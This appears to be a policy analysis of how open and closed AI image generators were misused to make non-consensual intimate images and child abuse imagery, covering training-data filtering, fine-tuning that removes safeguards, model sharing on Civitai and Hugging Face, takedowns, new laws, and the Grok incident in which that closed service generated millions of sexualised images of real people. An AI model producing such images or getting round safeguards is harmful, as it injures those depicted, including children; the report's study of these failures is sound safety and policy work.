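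The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is less complete than the attempt counts suggest. Raters judged the children from the filtered models to be about 15 on average, against 7 or 8 for the unfiltered ones. Counting both as successes misses much of the filter's effect, though sexual imagery of a 15-year-old is still CSAM. After fine-tuning, the age gap shrank to about three years. The stand-in could also make real misuse look easier or harder than it is. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs and sexual content is more complicated, so real misuse might be harder than the test implies. But offenders may also want images without faces, which the test did not cover. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot check how closely the stand-in matches real misuse.

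"No protection" is accurate for someone willing to fine-tune, but too strong for someone who downloads the weights and only types descriptions. That person faces the same limited obstacle as the user of a closed service with no other safeguards. Ó Ciardha and colleagues are more hopeful that filtered models can resist fine-tuning, but the study they cite for this tested language models.

### How the two studies fit together

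Kamachee and colleagues present filtering as an empirical success, while Creţu and colleagues find that it barely slows a user down. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kamachee and colleagues observed thousands of people who had an easier option, and most chose it. Creţu and colleagues tested what someone could do with only the filtered model and a willingness to work on it. The filters also differed. Stability AI removed sexual content and kept images of children, and Creţu and colleagues did the reverse. Their test with the cartoon character suggests that fine-tuning can defeat either kind of filter, though a cartoon character is probably easier to learn than realistic human anatomy.

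Some people added sexual content to the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.x and shared the results, producing 186 sexual variants. If 2.0 had been the only capable open-weight generator in 2022, more people would surely have tried. Filtering would then have delayed the ability to generate sexual images but not prevented it permanently, and the pictures would probably have been worse for a while. Filtering might also have kept out people who act on impulse. Kamachee and colleagues give particular weight to this group because many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill.

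Filtering one model's training data also does less good when unfiltered models are available. Ó Ciardha and colleagues observe that some developers still do not filter their data for CSAM, and that many older, unfiltered models remain easy to find. A developer who filters today mainly keeps its own model from giving abusers something better than they already have. Filtering helps more when the new model is much better than the old ones, because someone who wants the better pictures then has to do the extra work.

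### The cost to ordinary uses

Filtering out sexual images removes relatively little data. LAION's stricter clean version left out 3% of the index. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) applied a limit it describes as conservative to a smaller LAION collection and kept over 90% of it. By contrast, the child filter in the study by Creţu and colleagues discarded more than a quarter of the data, mostly because of false alarms.

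The filtered models did about as well as the others on standard measures of overall quality, but that loss showed up in unexpected places. The filtered model trained on pictures with faces had trouble drawing a playground, presumably because most people in playground pictures are children. When asked for a mother, filtered models drew women who looked older. When trained on the collection with faces, they also drew women and mothers more often in the style of a painting than a photograph. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. Creţu and colleagues expect larger collections to make the missing subjects easier to draw again, but not to correct the skew in how the model depicts them.

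Filtering out sexual images also hinders adults who want to make lawful erotic pictures that depict no real person, or that depict people who have agreed to it, because a model needs the same ability to make these pictures as to make NCII. How much this matters depends on how one values such uses, and the backlash against Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that a fair number of users valued them. A company competing for those users therefore also has a commercial reason not to filter.

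### What developers report

Black Forest Labs, a German-American company that makes the FLUX family of open-weight image generators, has described its precautions more fully than most. It joined the Internet Watch Foundation in March 2025 and gained access to the charity's detection tools, as the foundation announced in *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). The company stated on the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, released that November, that it had filtered the training data for several categories of sexual content and for known CSAM.

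In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs added results from an outside firm, Cinder, which it had hired to try nearly 4,000 requests for NCII and CSAM on its models and on rival open-weight generators. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as the other popular models. Filtering may deserve only part of the credit. The company also reported that suppression after training had cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Those earlier versions had presumably learned from the same filtered data, so the filter alone seems to have left most of the failures in place. Fine-tuning often undoes safeguards like suppression.

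Cinder's tests did not cover fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledged this, and said it expected its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser would need. That is plausible, but the company has not published any measurement of the increase. This matters especially for its products because it releases some models specifically for fine-tuning, including the base version of a smaller model it announced in October 2026 in *FLUX 3 Image Klein*.

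Outsiders can't check the filtering. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models really are, found no list of data sources for FLUX.2. In its *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June 2026, Black Forest Labs stated only that it takes steps to filter harmful and illegal content. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the company completed its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for FLUX 3 in August. The official form asks for a general description of how the developer removed illegal content and does not require details of its internal practices. The company answered with one sentence and a link to its policy. The summary gives no figures for how many sexual images the filter found, how many it missed or how much of the collection it removed.

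Other developers disclose less. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed ten families of open-weight video generators and found only one published account of filtering for sexual content, a single sentence from Alibaba. The developers of one other family said by email that they had filtered their data but did not explain how.

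## How altered models were shared, and what takedowns and laws changed

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people decide how to alter and share it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which only a few companies train the base models and a few hosting platforms, mainly Civitai and Hugging Face, distribute them. Many more people download the models, alter them and upload the variants, which others may alter again. Some variants go to people who know how to run them, and others power apps for customers with no technical skill.

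A customer of an "undressing" app uploads an ordinary photograph, perhaps from a school yearbook or a social media page, and gets back a fake nude within minutes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes these apps as a multi-million-dollar economy. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that such websites get over 40 million visitors a month. The customer never handles any model weights. The app's operator could screen requests, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, but its business depends on not doing so.

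The trade also depends on more than models. Ding and colleagues mapped eleven kinds of technology that support it, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment firms. They compare current prevention efforts to whack-a-mole, because when one image, app or model is taken down, another soon appears. Similarly, in 2018 Reddit closed a forum with over 90,000 subscribers where members put celebrities' faces into pornography, and many of them moved to a website that specialised in it.

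### What the platforms hosted

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the public records of every model variant on Civitai whose uploader had tagged it as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Four in five were adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month.

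"Celebrity" was a loose label. Over 1,000 of the variants had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one such person had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many uploaders reported needing only about 20 pictures of the person to make a variant.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the variants target women, comes from a smaller sample. To build it, the researchers searched both Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, excluded those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people appeared from their names to be women. The larger set probably has a similar imbalance, since uploaders had tagged 6,883 of its variants as female and 99 as male, though most had neither tag.

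It is harder to say how many of these variants people used for NCII. About 15% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words, and a variant that only reproduces someone's likeness can still be used to make NCII. The tags therefore understate the possible abuse, but treating all 34,439 variants as NCII generators would overstate it, since some people wanted ordinary portraits. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't narrow the range. Download counts also don't show how many pictures, if any, people made with each file.

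The study covered only what people shared publicly, so it probably missed most model variants made to depict private individuals. Somebody who wants sexual images of a classmate has little reason to publish the file. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one anonymous forum in which non-celebrities made up 56% of the targets of AI "nudification", compared with under 5% in earlier research.

A few people did much of the uploading. Half of the 2,804 users who had shared a celebrity variant had shared only one, while one user had shared 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX model. By December, 44% of the new FLUX adapters on Civitai that met the study's criteria depicted identifiable people. The older generators had already been available for two years, so the better base model seems to have prompted the new uploads.

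At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its site but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual example pictures. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter, since it prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 model variants there that depicted identifiable people, and no reference to consent in any of the descriptions they examined.

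Civitai appears to have enforced its rules on children much better. The researchers found no variant whose stated purpose was making photorealistic images of children, though their search of names and descriptions would have missed disguised files. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. The contrast suggests that the thousands of celebrity variants were there because Civitai allowed them.

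### Paid requests and video models

Civitai also ran a marketplace where users could offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 public requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for an adapter, which the buyer could keep using and sharing, and 30% were for a finished picture. Requests for sexual content made up 48% of the total, and by September 2024 they made up more than half of each week's requests.

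Of these requests, 323 asked for a real person's likeness, with 289 targeting women and 31 targeting men. Only 24 were openly sexual. This is probably an undercount, because the software used to identify real people could check only the text, not the pictures, in requests that Civitai had already rated as explicit. A buyer could also request an innocent-looking adapter and use it to make sexual images in private. The recorded rewards for sexual requests averaged $6, so people who couldn't train an adapter could pay someone else very little to do it.

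Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them. The site had an automatic notice for such requests, which said that only non-sexual images were allowed and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. The second figure is based on just 24 requests, but the notice was clearly often missing from sexual requests, where it mattered most.

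Kamachee and colleagues found that in 2025 open-weight video generators were following the same pattern as image generators. They searched Reddit for mentions of ten popular model families. Two of these, from Alibaba and Stability AI, accounted for 86% of the results in forums for sexual content and 40% in general ones. On Civitai, however, Alibaba's models accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so their lead there came mostly from general popularity. Like the figures for image models, these cover all sexual content, not only abuse imagery.

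### Civitai's ban and what followed

In May 2025, Civitai extended its ban from paid requests to models, prohibiting any designed to recreate a real person's likeness. According to Kamachee and colleagues, it acted after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. A site that sells subscriptions and virtual currency can't easily do without card payments, so a payment firm can force a change that years of criticism have not. The news outlet 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual sexual images.

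Users responded by organising to archive over 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face, whose policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Some were designed to make NCII of celebrities, including people who had been minors when the source pictures were taken. Some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and other prohibited models remained even after Hugging Face had removed some. A separate website archives Civitai's models so that people can avoid Civitai's moderation.

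The re-upload only partly undid the effect of the ban. The five thousand re-uploaded files are about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. A user who wants one now has to know where to look, and newcomers no longer come across them while browsing a site with millions of members. But the Hawkins and Ghosh studies both collected their data before the ban, so neither can show whether it led people to make fewer images.

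By 2026 the platforms still had not removed all abusive material. In May, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal a model meant for abuse and found over 29,000 results, most of them on Civitai. Several of the words are common and innocent, so the results are models to check rather than a count of abusive ones. Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2026 that paid requests for content depicting real people were still on Civitai more than a year after the site had banned them.

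Removing a base model has had even less effect than removing variants. A few months after Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in August 2024, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the model was getting over 3 million downloads a month on the same platform. Other users had presumably re-uploaded copies, which the licence allowed. Thousands of harmless projects depended on the file.

Models also have no takedown system comparable to the one for images. Platforms can match a known image by its hash, even after small changes. Mai and colleagues explain that a victim who suspects that a model depicts them faces a much harder problem. The obvious way for the platform to check the complaint is to run the model, which could create new intimate images of the victim. Researchers have tried to develop fingerprints that would identify an altered model, but people can get around many of the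 existing methods.

### What the laws cover and whom they bind

Most of the laws cover images, so they apply to the people who make or share them and the sites that host them. Laws on the models themselves are newer, and few apply to the developer of a general-purpose generator.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Users | In force since 6 February 2026 |
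| UK offence on generators of fake intimate images | People and companies that make, adapt or supply them; hosts that know of one and leave it up | In force since 29 June 2026; up to 3 years in prison |
| UK offence on CSAM generators | The same groups, and people who possess one | Passed in April 2026 but not in force in late August; up to 5 years in prison |
| UK defence for authorised testing | Binds nobody; protects approved testers | Passed in April 2026; not yet operational in November |
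| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who share images; platforms that host images | Enacted in 2025 |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers and providers of image generators | Enacted in April 2025 |

In England and Wales, a 1978 law against indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children already covers realistic AI-generated CSAM. The law took longer to cover sexual fakes of adults. Parliament first made it illegal to share them, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* then brought into force the offence of creating or requesting one.

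The UK then passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating CSAM. The definition includes programs, services and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a small adapter file. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police, reports that the Act became law on 29 April but only some provisions took effect in June. The offence on CSAM generators was not among them, and in late August the official text still marked it as awaiting a start date.

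The offence of making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images came into force in June. It does not cover possession. The Act applies an objective test of whether a reasonable person would think the maker or supplier intended the generator for that use. Anyone charged has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October.

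Mai and colleagues read the CSAM offence as covering only tools made with the intention of creating CSAM. On that reading, a company that releases a general-purpose model with weak safeguards probably commits no offence, even if thousands of people later abuse the model. Someone who trains and uploads an adapter to create CSAM does commit one. If that person is neither British nor in Britain, though, prosecutors will have difficulty, because the offences apply abroad only to UK nationals and companies.

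A hosting platform is not liable under either offence if it did not know what a file was when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out. This protection is sensible for a site with millions of files, but it also gives a cautious host a reason not to look closely, since its duty under these offences begins only when it knows what a file is. Other British rules put more pressure on hosts of images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, and the government announced further duties for platforms in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) that November.

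Some lawyers might try to apply the older image laws to models. British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an illegal picture as equivalent to the picture, so that offenders can't avoid the law by compressing a file. Mai and colleagues doubt that this rule extends easily to model weights. A compressed file corresponds to one picture, while a model stores patterns from its whole training set. In one study they cite, researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images from a model and got near copies of only 109.

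In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to share NCII but not to create or possess it. Platforms must act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The Act does not mention the models that make the images, so a platform could remove all the reported images and still host the altered model that produced them.

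In 2002 the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic CSAM is protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions. Whether an image is obscene depends on community standards and artistic value, which software cannot determine from the image alone.

Several states go further and regulate tools. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or NCII. Tennessee's law covers tools designed for CSAM. Minnesota's law depends on what a service does, and prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, unless the user has to apply substantial skill. That exception could exempt someone who publishes raw weights, but a nudifying app built on them would still be illegal.

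Arkansas Act 827 reaches furthest up the supply chain. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make illegal fakes if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote does not require the company to have intended abuse. It is unclear how a court would apply the law to open weights. A filter that any user can switch off would be a poor candidate for a reasonable safeguard, while filtering the training data would be a much better one.

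European Union law requires platforms to remove illegal content after a report, and makers of image generators to label their output as synthetic. Neither rule stops people from training an altered version of a generator to produce abuse imagery. The EU was still negotiating rules specific to AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2026, when the Internet Watch Foundation urged it to act after finding more such images in six months than in all of 2025.

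Most of these laws are too new to judge by their results. Mai and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no prosecutions under the generator offences in England and Wales or the United States. They expect intent to be hard to prove when police seize a computer that holds a model but no written requests or finished pictures. An offender can also combine a general model with a likeness adapter, neither of which is an abuse generator by itself.

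### Checking a model without making illegal images

Developers and hosts can't test whether a model can produce CSAM by trying to generate it, because a successful test would be a crime. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) notes that in the United States this rules out a common way of examining models, and that platforms do not always assess the models they host.

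The UK's answer is a legal defence for organisations that the government authorises to test models. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, introduced it as a government amendment that also covered non-consensual intimate imagery and extreme pornography. In the debate that followed, a speaker told the House of Lords that developers and child-safety organisations risked prosecution if their tests produced illegal images (*Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). The defence does not require developers to have their models tested, and a developer could publish a model that failed.

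Hosts can also check a model without letting it finish a picture. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to find variants that specialise in CSAM using this approach. As Mai and colleagues describe it, the software feeds random noise into a model with the adapter attached and records the activity inside. An adapter changes how the model responds even to meaningless input, and a second program, trained on examples, uses these differences to sort adapters by what they specialise in. The host gets a warning without anyone having to create or look at an image.

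The researchers took similar care in developing the method. They worked with lawful adult material, screened it with Thorn's detection software, and never possessed CSAM or adapters that specialise in it. They still report an evaluation on such adapters, which suggests that an organisation with legal authority ran it. Other groups are seeking the same information in other ways; *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), for instance, concerns only the adapters' weights.

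If these methods work reliably on a large scale, hosts will have a much weaker excuse for not checking what users upload. So far the methods suit small adapters better than whole models, and Mai and colleagues want more tests against people who deliberately disguise a file. The methods also detect types of content rather than particular people, so they would find nothing sexual in a likeness adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a neighbour. A platform can deal with such files only through a rule against unauthorised likenesses, like the one Civitai adopted.

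### Whether safeguards still matter after an unsafe release

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards are now pointless because an abuser can always use the least safe model in circulation. On this view, a careful developer gives up some quality and some customers and protects nobody. The history gives the argument some support, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 came back after its removal and users preserved thousands of variants that Civitai had banned.

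They mainly reply that most people are not that determined. Friction, meaning added effort, cost or exposure, deters some misuse even when it makes none of it impossible. Their evidence comes from online piracy, where free copies of almost everything remain available to anyone who searches hard enough. A 2023 study by Smith concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. An earlier study by Danaher and colleagues found that users moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. The pirated files stayed online in both cases.

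The comparison is reasonable for casual offenders, such as unskilled teenagers. A boy who can make a fake nude of a classmate in two minutes on his phone may not do it if he first has to find, install and run a model. Even if hosting platforms remove every variant they have, he can still use an undressing app whose operator keeps its own copy. Action against these apps, and the app stores, advertisers and payment firms that support them, is therefore likely to hinder this group more than another round of model removals.

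Piracy differs from image abuse, however, because people who give up looking for a pirated film can buy the same film. Nobody sells a lawful version of a sexual image of an unwilling classmate, so some people who meet an obstacle may try harder. The sales figures also count people who started paying, not those who kept pirating. They show that friction can change behaviour on a large scale, but not how much NCII it would prevent.

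A second reply doesn't rely on the comparison. The argument holds only if the models already available are as good as the next ones, and they repeatedly haven't been. Uploads of celebrity variants surged after FLUX arrived, although Stable Diffusion had been free for two years. Open-weight image generators were widespread by 2025, but making convincing video still depended on developers releasing new models. As with filtering, a safeguard does the most good on a model that is better than what abusers already have. Kamachee and colleagues add that early choices tend to last, because communities build their tools and habits around the first good model they get.

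Safeguards may also help prosecutors. A suspect can say they downloaded a base model for something else, even if it readily produces abuse images. But if safeguards keep the model from readily producing them, someone has to add the ability, and the adapter is evidence of what that person intended. Mai and colleagues cite a proposal to make the maker of a variant liable for a harmful ability that the base model lacked.

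None of this does much to stop a committed offender. People who seek out CSAM share manuals and tutorials, and Creţu and colleagues removed most of a filtered model's protection with only minutes of fine-tuning. A committed offender will put up with slow downloads and awkward searches, and needs to get a working model only once to have it permanently. They can also share it with people who would not make their own. The user who uploaded 975 variants saved thousands of others the trouble of training one, so these obstacles hold back casual users only while platforms and police can keep such models hard to get.

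## What closed image services blocked and what they let through

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has three powers that it would give up by publishing the weights. It can check requests and finished pictures, and refuse them before the user receives anything. It can record who asked for what. It can also change the system later for everyone at once, because no user has a copy of the old version. A closed service may not use all of these powers, though people tend to assume it does. Its operator may set the filters loosely, never read the records, or leave a known fault unfixed.

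A company has these powers because the model runs on servers it controls, so a company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers has them too. However, a customer it turns away can download the same model and use it at home.

### DALL-E 2's record

The best evidence that closure helped is still that nobody is known to have used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of chosen individuals. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers later got some sexual content past its safeguards. They also report that OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system as problems emerged, so the company was using all three powers.

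Refusal probably prevented most of the misuse. OpenAI's monitoring confirmed very few violations in the first weeks, which suggests that the filters and the choice of early users left few to find. Filtering the training data also helped, and OpenAI could have done the same for an open release.

The useful part of the record is also short, because abusers lacked Stable Diffusion as an alternative only from April to August 2022, and OpenAI was still restricting access to DALL-E 2 for much of that time. A lack of abuse after August may simply mean that abusers had gone elsewhere.

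### Offenders who avoid cloud services

According to *Harm without limits* (2026), Internet Watch Foundation analysts have seen offenders advise one another not to make CSAM with cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine. Some dark-web forums ban members who try. The offenders fear that the company will keep their requests and that someone could trace the activity to them. Open-weight models, which they can run offline, remain their usual tools.

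This is deterrence by exposure. Unlike a filter, which acts on requests already made, fear of exposure stops people from making the request, so it can work even where the filters are weak. The effect depends on what people believe about the operator, and testers can't measure it by sending trial requests to a service. The same records also take some privacy from lawful users.

These offenders seem to accept somewhat lower quality out of caution, since the foundation cites an estimate that open-weight models lag several months behind the best commercial ones. The loss may matter little in practice, because a model run at home blocks no requests and its owner can train it further.

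The finding rests on what analysts saw in the forums of particular communities whose members care a great deal about anonymity, so it does not show what share of all offenders avoid cloud services. Some members had presumably tried these services, since the forums would otherwise have had no reason for a ban.

### Two cases at Microsoft

In January 2024, sexual images of a famous American singer spread on the social network X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. 404 Media linked the images to a Telegram group whose members used tools including Microsoft's Designer, which ran on DALL-E 3. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its filters for explicit content, but it tightened its checks within days.

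If the reports were right, Designer's refusals had failed here, and the public learned of the problem from journalists rather than from Microsoft's monitoring. Microsoft's ability to change the service was more useful, because once it had tightened Designer, nobody could keep using the looser version. Members of the group could still move to another tool.

In the other case, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a US federal court in December 2024, and the suit became public the next month. Microsoft alleged that a group had stolen customers' credentials for its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to other people, who made prohibited images, including intimate images of celebrities. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

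Monitoring was the main safeguard in this case. Microsoft could notice the strange use of its customers' accounts, cancel the credentials and take evidence to a court. But the case also shows that the risk of being identified can fail to deter misuse, because activity on a stolen account points to the account's owner. Both cases show that well-funded closed services let through some images they are meant to block, but neither produced a public count of those images, so the scale is unknown.

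### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, which he also owns. Ding and colleagues class its image generator, Aurora, as a closed model. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. The account posted the results on X, so the same service made and distributed the images. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but produced pictures of people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

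Photo editing of this kind meant that targeting a private person no longer required fine-tuning or an adapter, which had been a significant obstacle in 2022. One photograph and a short request were enough. Grok, a closed service, now offered anyone with an X account much of what abusers had got from customising open weights. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

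The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* dates the analysis to 5 and 6 January and reports that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined. This comparison does not show that Grok had overtaken open-weight models, because nobody can count the images people make on their own computers.

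The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times made its own estimate, and *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that both analyses put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

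The Center's estimate for eleven days works out at about 11,400 images an hour, well above Oh's figure. The two analyses covered different periods and probably used different criteria for what counted as sexualised. Not every sexualised image is NCII, either. Musk had shared a bikini picture of himself that Grok had made, and other users may have done the same.

The figure for children is the least certain because it rests on 101 pictures. If the sample was random, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the images as "at least" 23,000 items of CSAM. This claims more than the estimate does, since some images may have been sexualised without being explicit enough to count as CSAM. Even allowing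 generously for these uncertainties, a closed service produced sexual images of real people on a scale that nobody has reported for DALL-E 2.

Grok's refusals failed because xAI had set the limits so loosely. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

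Monitoring also failed to deter many users, who made their requests in public from their own accounts. Exposure deters people only if they expect someone to act on it, and these users may have had little to fear. In England and Wales, for instance, the offence of creating a sexual fake of an adult was not yet in force. Some dark-web offenders warned each other that xAI's generator was too risky to use, but less careful users still got it to produce thousands of sexualised images that probably showed children.

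### What X and xAI changed

X's first step, on 8 or 9 January, was to let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Ding and colleagues explain that this did little to contain the model itself. Like many models, it was available in several places, and free users could still reach it through Grok's website, its phone app and another part of X.

X went further after authorities in several countries had begun to act, blocking altered images of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide and newly generated ones wherever they were illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates this restriction to 14 January and adds that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs. A week later, OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents,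 recorded that people were still making sexualised images with Grok, including of real people. Reuters also found that Grok still produced such images when users said the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED still found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

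Output on X itself very probably fell, because X first shut out everyone who did not pay and then blocked the most common kind of request. But the large counts from January cover only what appeared on X in the days before the wider block. They don't measure how many images people went on making privately in the app or on the website, which xAI is best placed to know. The fakes that WIRED found don't establish that number either, because some may have been months old. They do show that a model's earlier output stays in place after the model is changed, until someone deletes it.

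A company can correct a closed service, at least in part. Within about two weeks of the surge, X had changed what users around the world could get from Grok's account, and none of them could keep the earlier version. Stability AI never had that option with the first Stable Diffusion. But X and xAI acted late, and they left other routes to the same model open.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were deliberately removed or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. In support, the article links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect, but have not proved, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. The incentive would be a serious problem even without any such intent, because an operator that gains attention from abuse has less reason to use its power to stop it.

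### Regulators and courts

Outside pressure was therefore also needed, and most of it was slow. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over what Grok did on X, but had much less power over the same model in a separate app. It also announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok in February and March,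 using their own accounts.

By October Ofcom had reached no finding on illegal images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, that X had fixed this, and that the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports behind the investigation. Ofcom then dropped child-protection duties from the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers withdraw, or to block the site in the UK.

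The European Union's case was also still open in early December. The European Commission had announced it on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), saying it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to make such assessments. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One described the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

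An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best response when regulators have yet to enforce the ones they have. The Grok case partly supports this view, because X already had a duty to assess such risks before the surge. But the gap in Ofcom's jurisdiction supports adding rules, since a regulator cannot enforce a law against a company the law does not cover.

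In the United States, California opened an inquiry, but the federal response was weaker. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok had kept operating there with limited government intervention. Private lawsuits have accused xAI of training Grok on CSAM and leaving out standard industry safeguards. Vergnolle's December article treats these as allegations and mentions no judgment. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

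Apple could act faster than any of these authorities. Ding and colleagues cite an April NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the sexual fakes. A store can do that without proving a breach of the law, much as payment firms could put pressure on Civitai. Apple and the authorities all had one company to question and one service to test. Regulators have no equivalent company or service to investigate when people run altered open-weight models at home.

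### Openness and safeguards together

Comparisons of open and closed image models usually set the first Stable Diffusion against DALL-E 2. They differed in both openness and safeguards, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered. Grok helps separate the two factors because it was closed but poorly safeguarded. The table sorts the main examples by what each developer did before the abuse, because sorting them by how much abuse followed would make the result true by definition.

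| | Well safeguarded | Poorly safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | DALL-E 2: no known large-scale abuse of chosen individuals. Moderate evidence | Grok in early January 2026: an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Good evidence |
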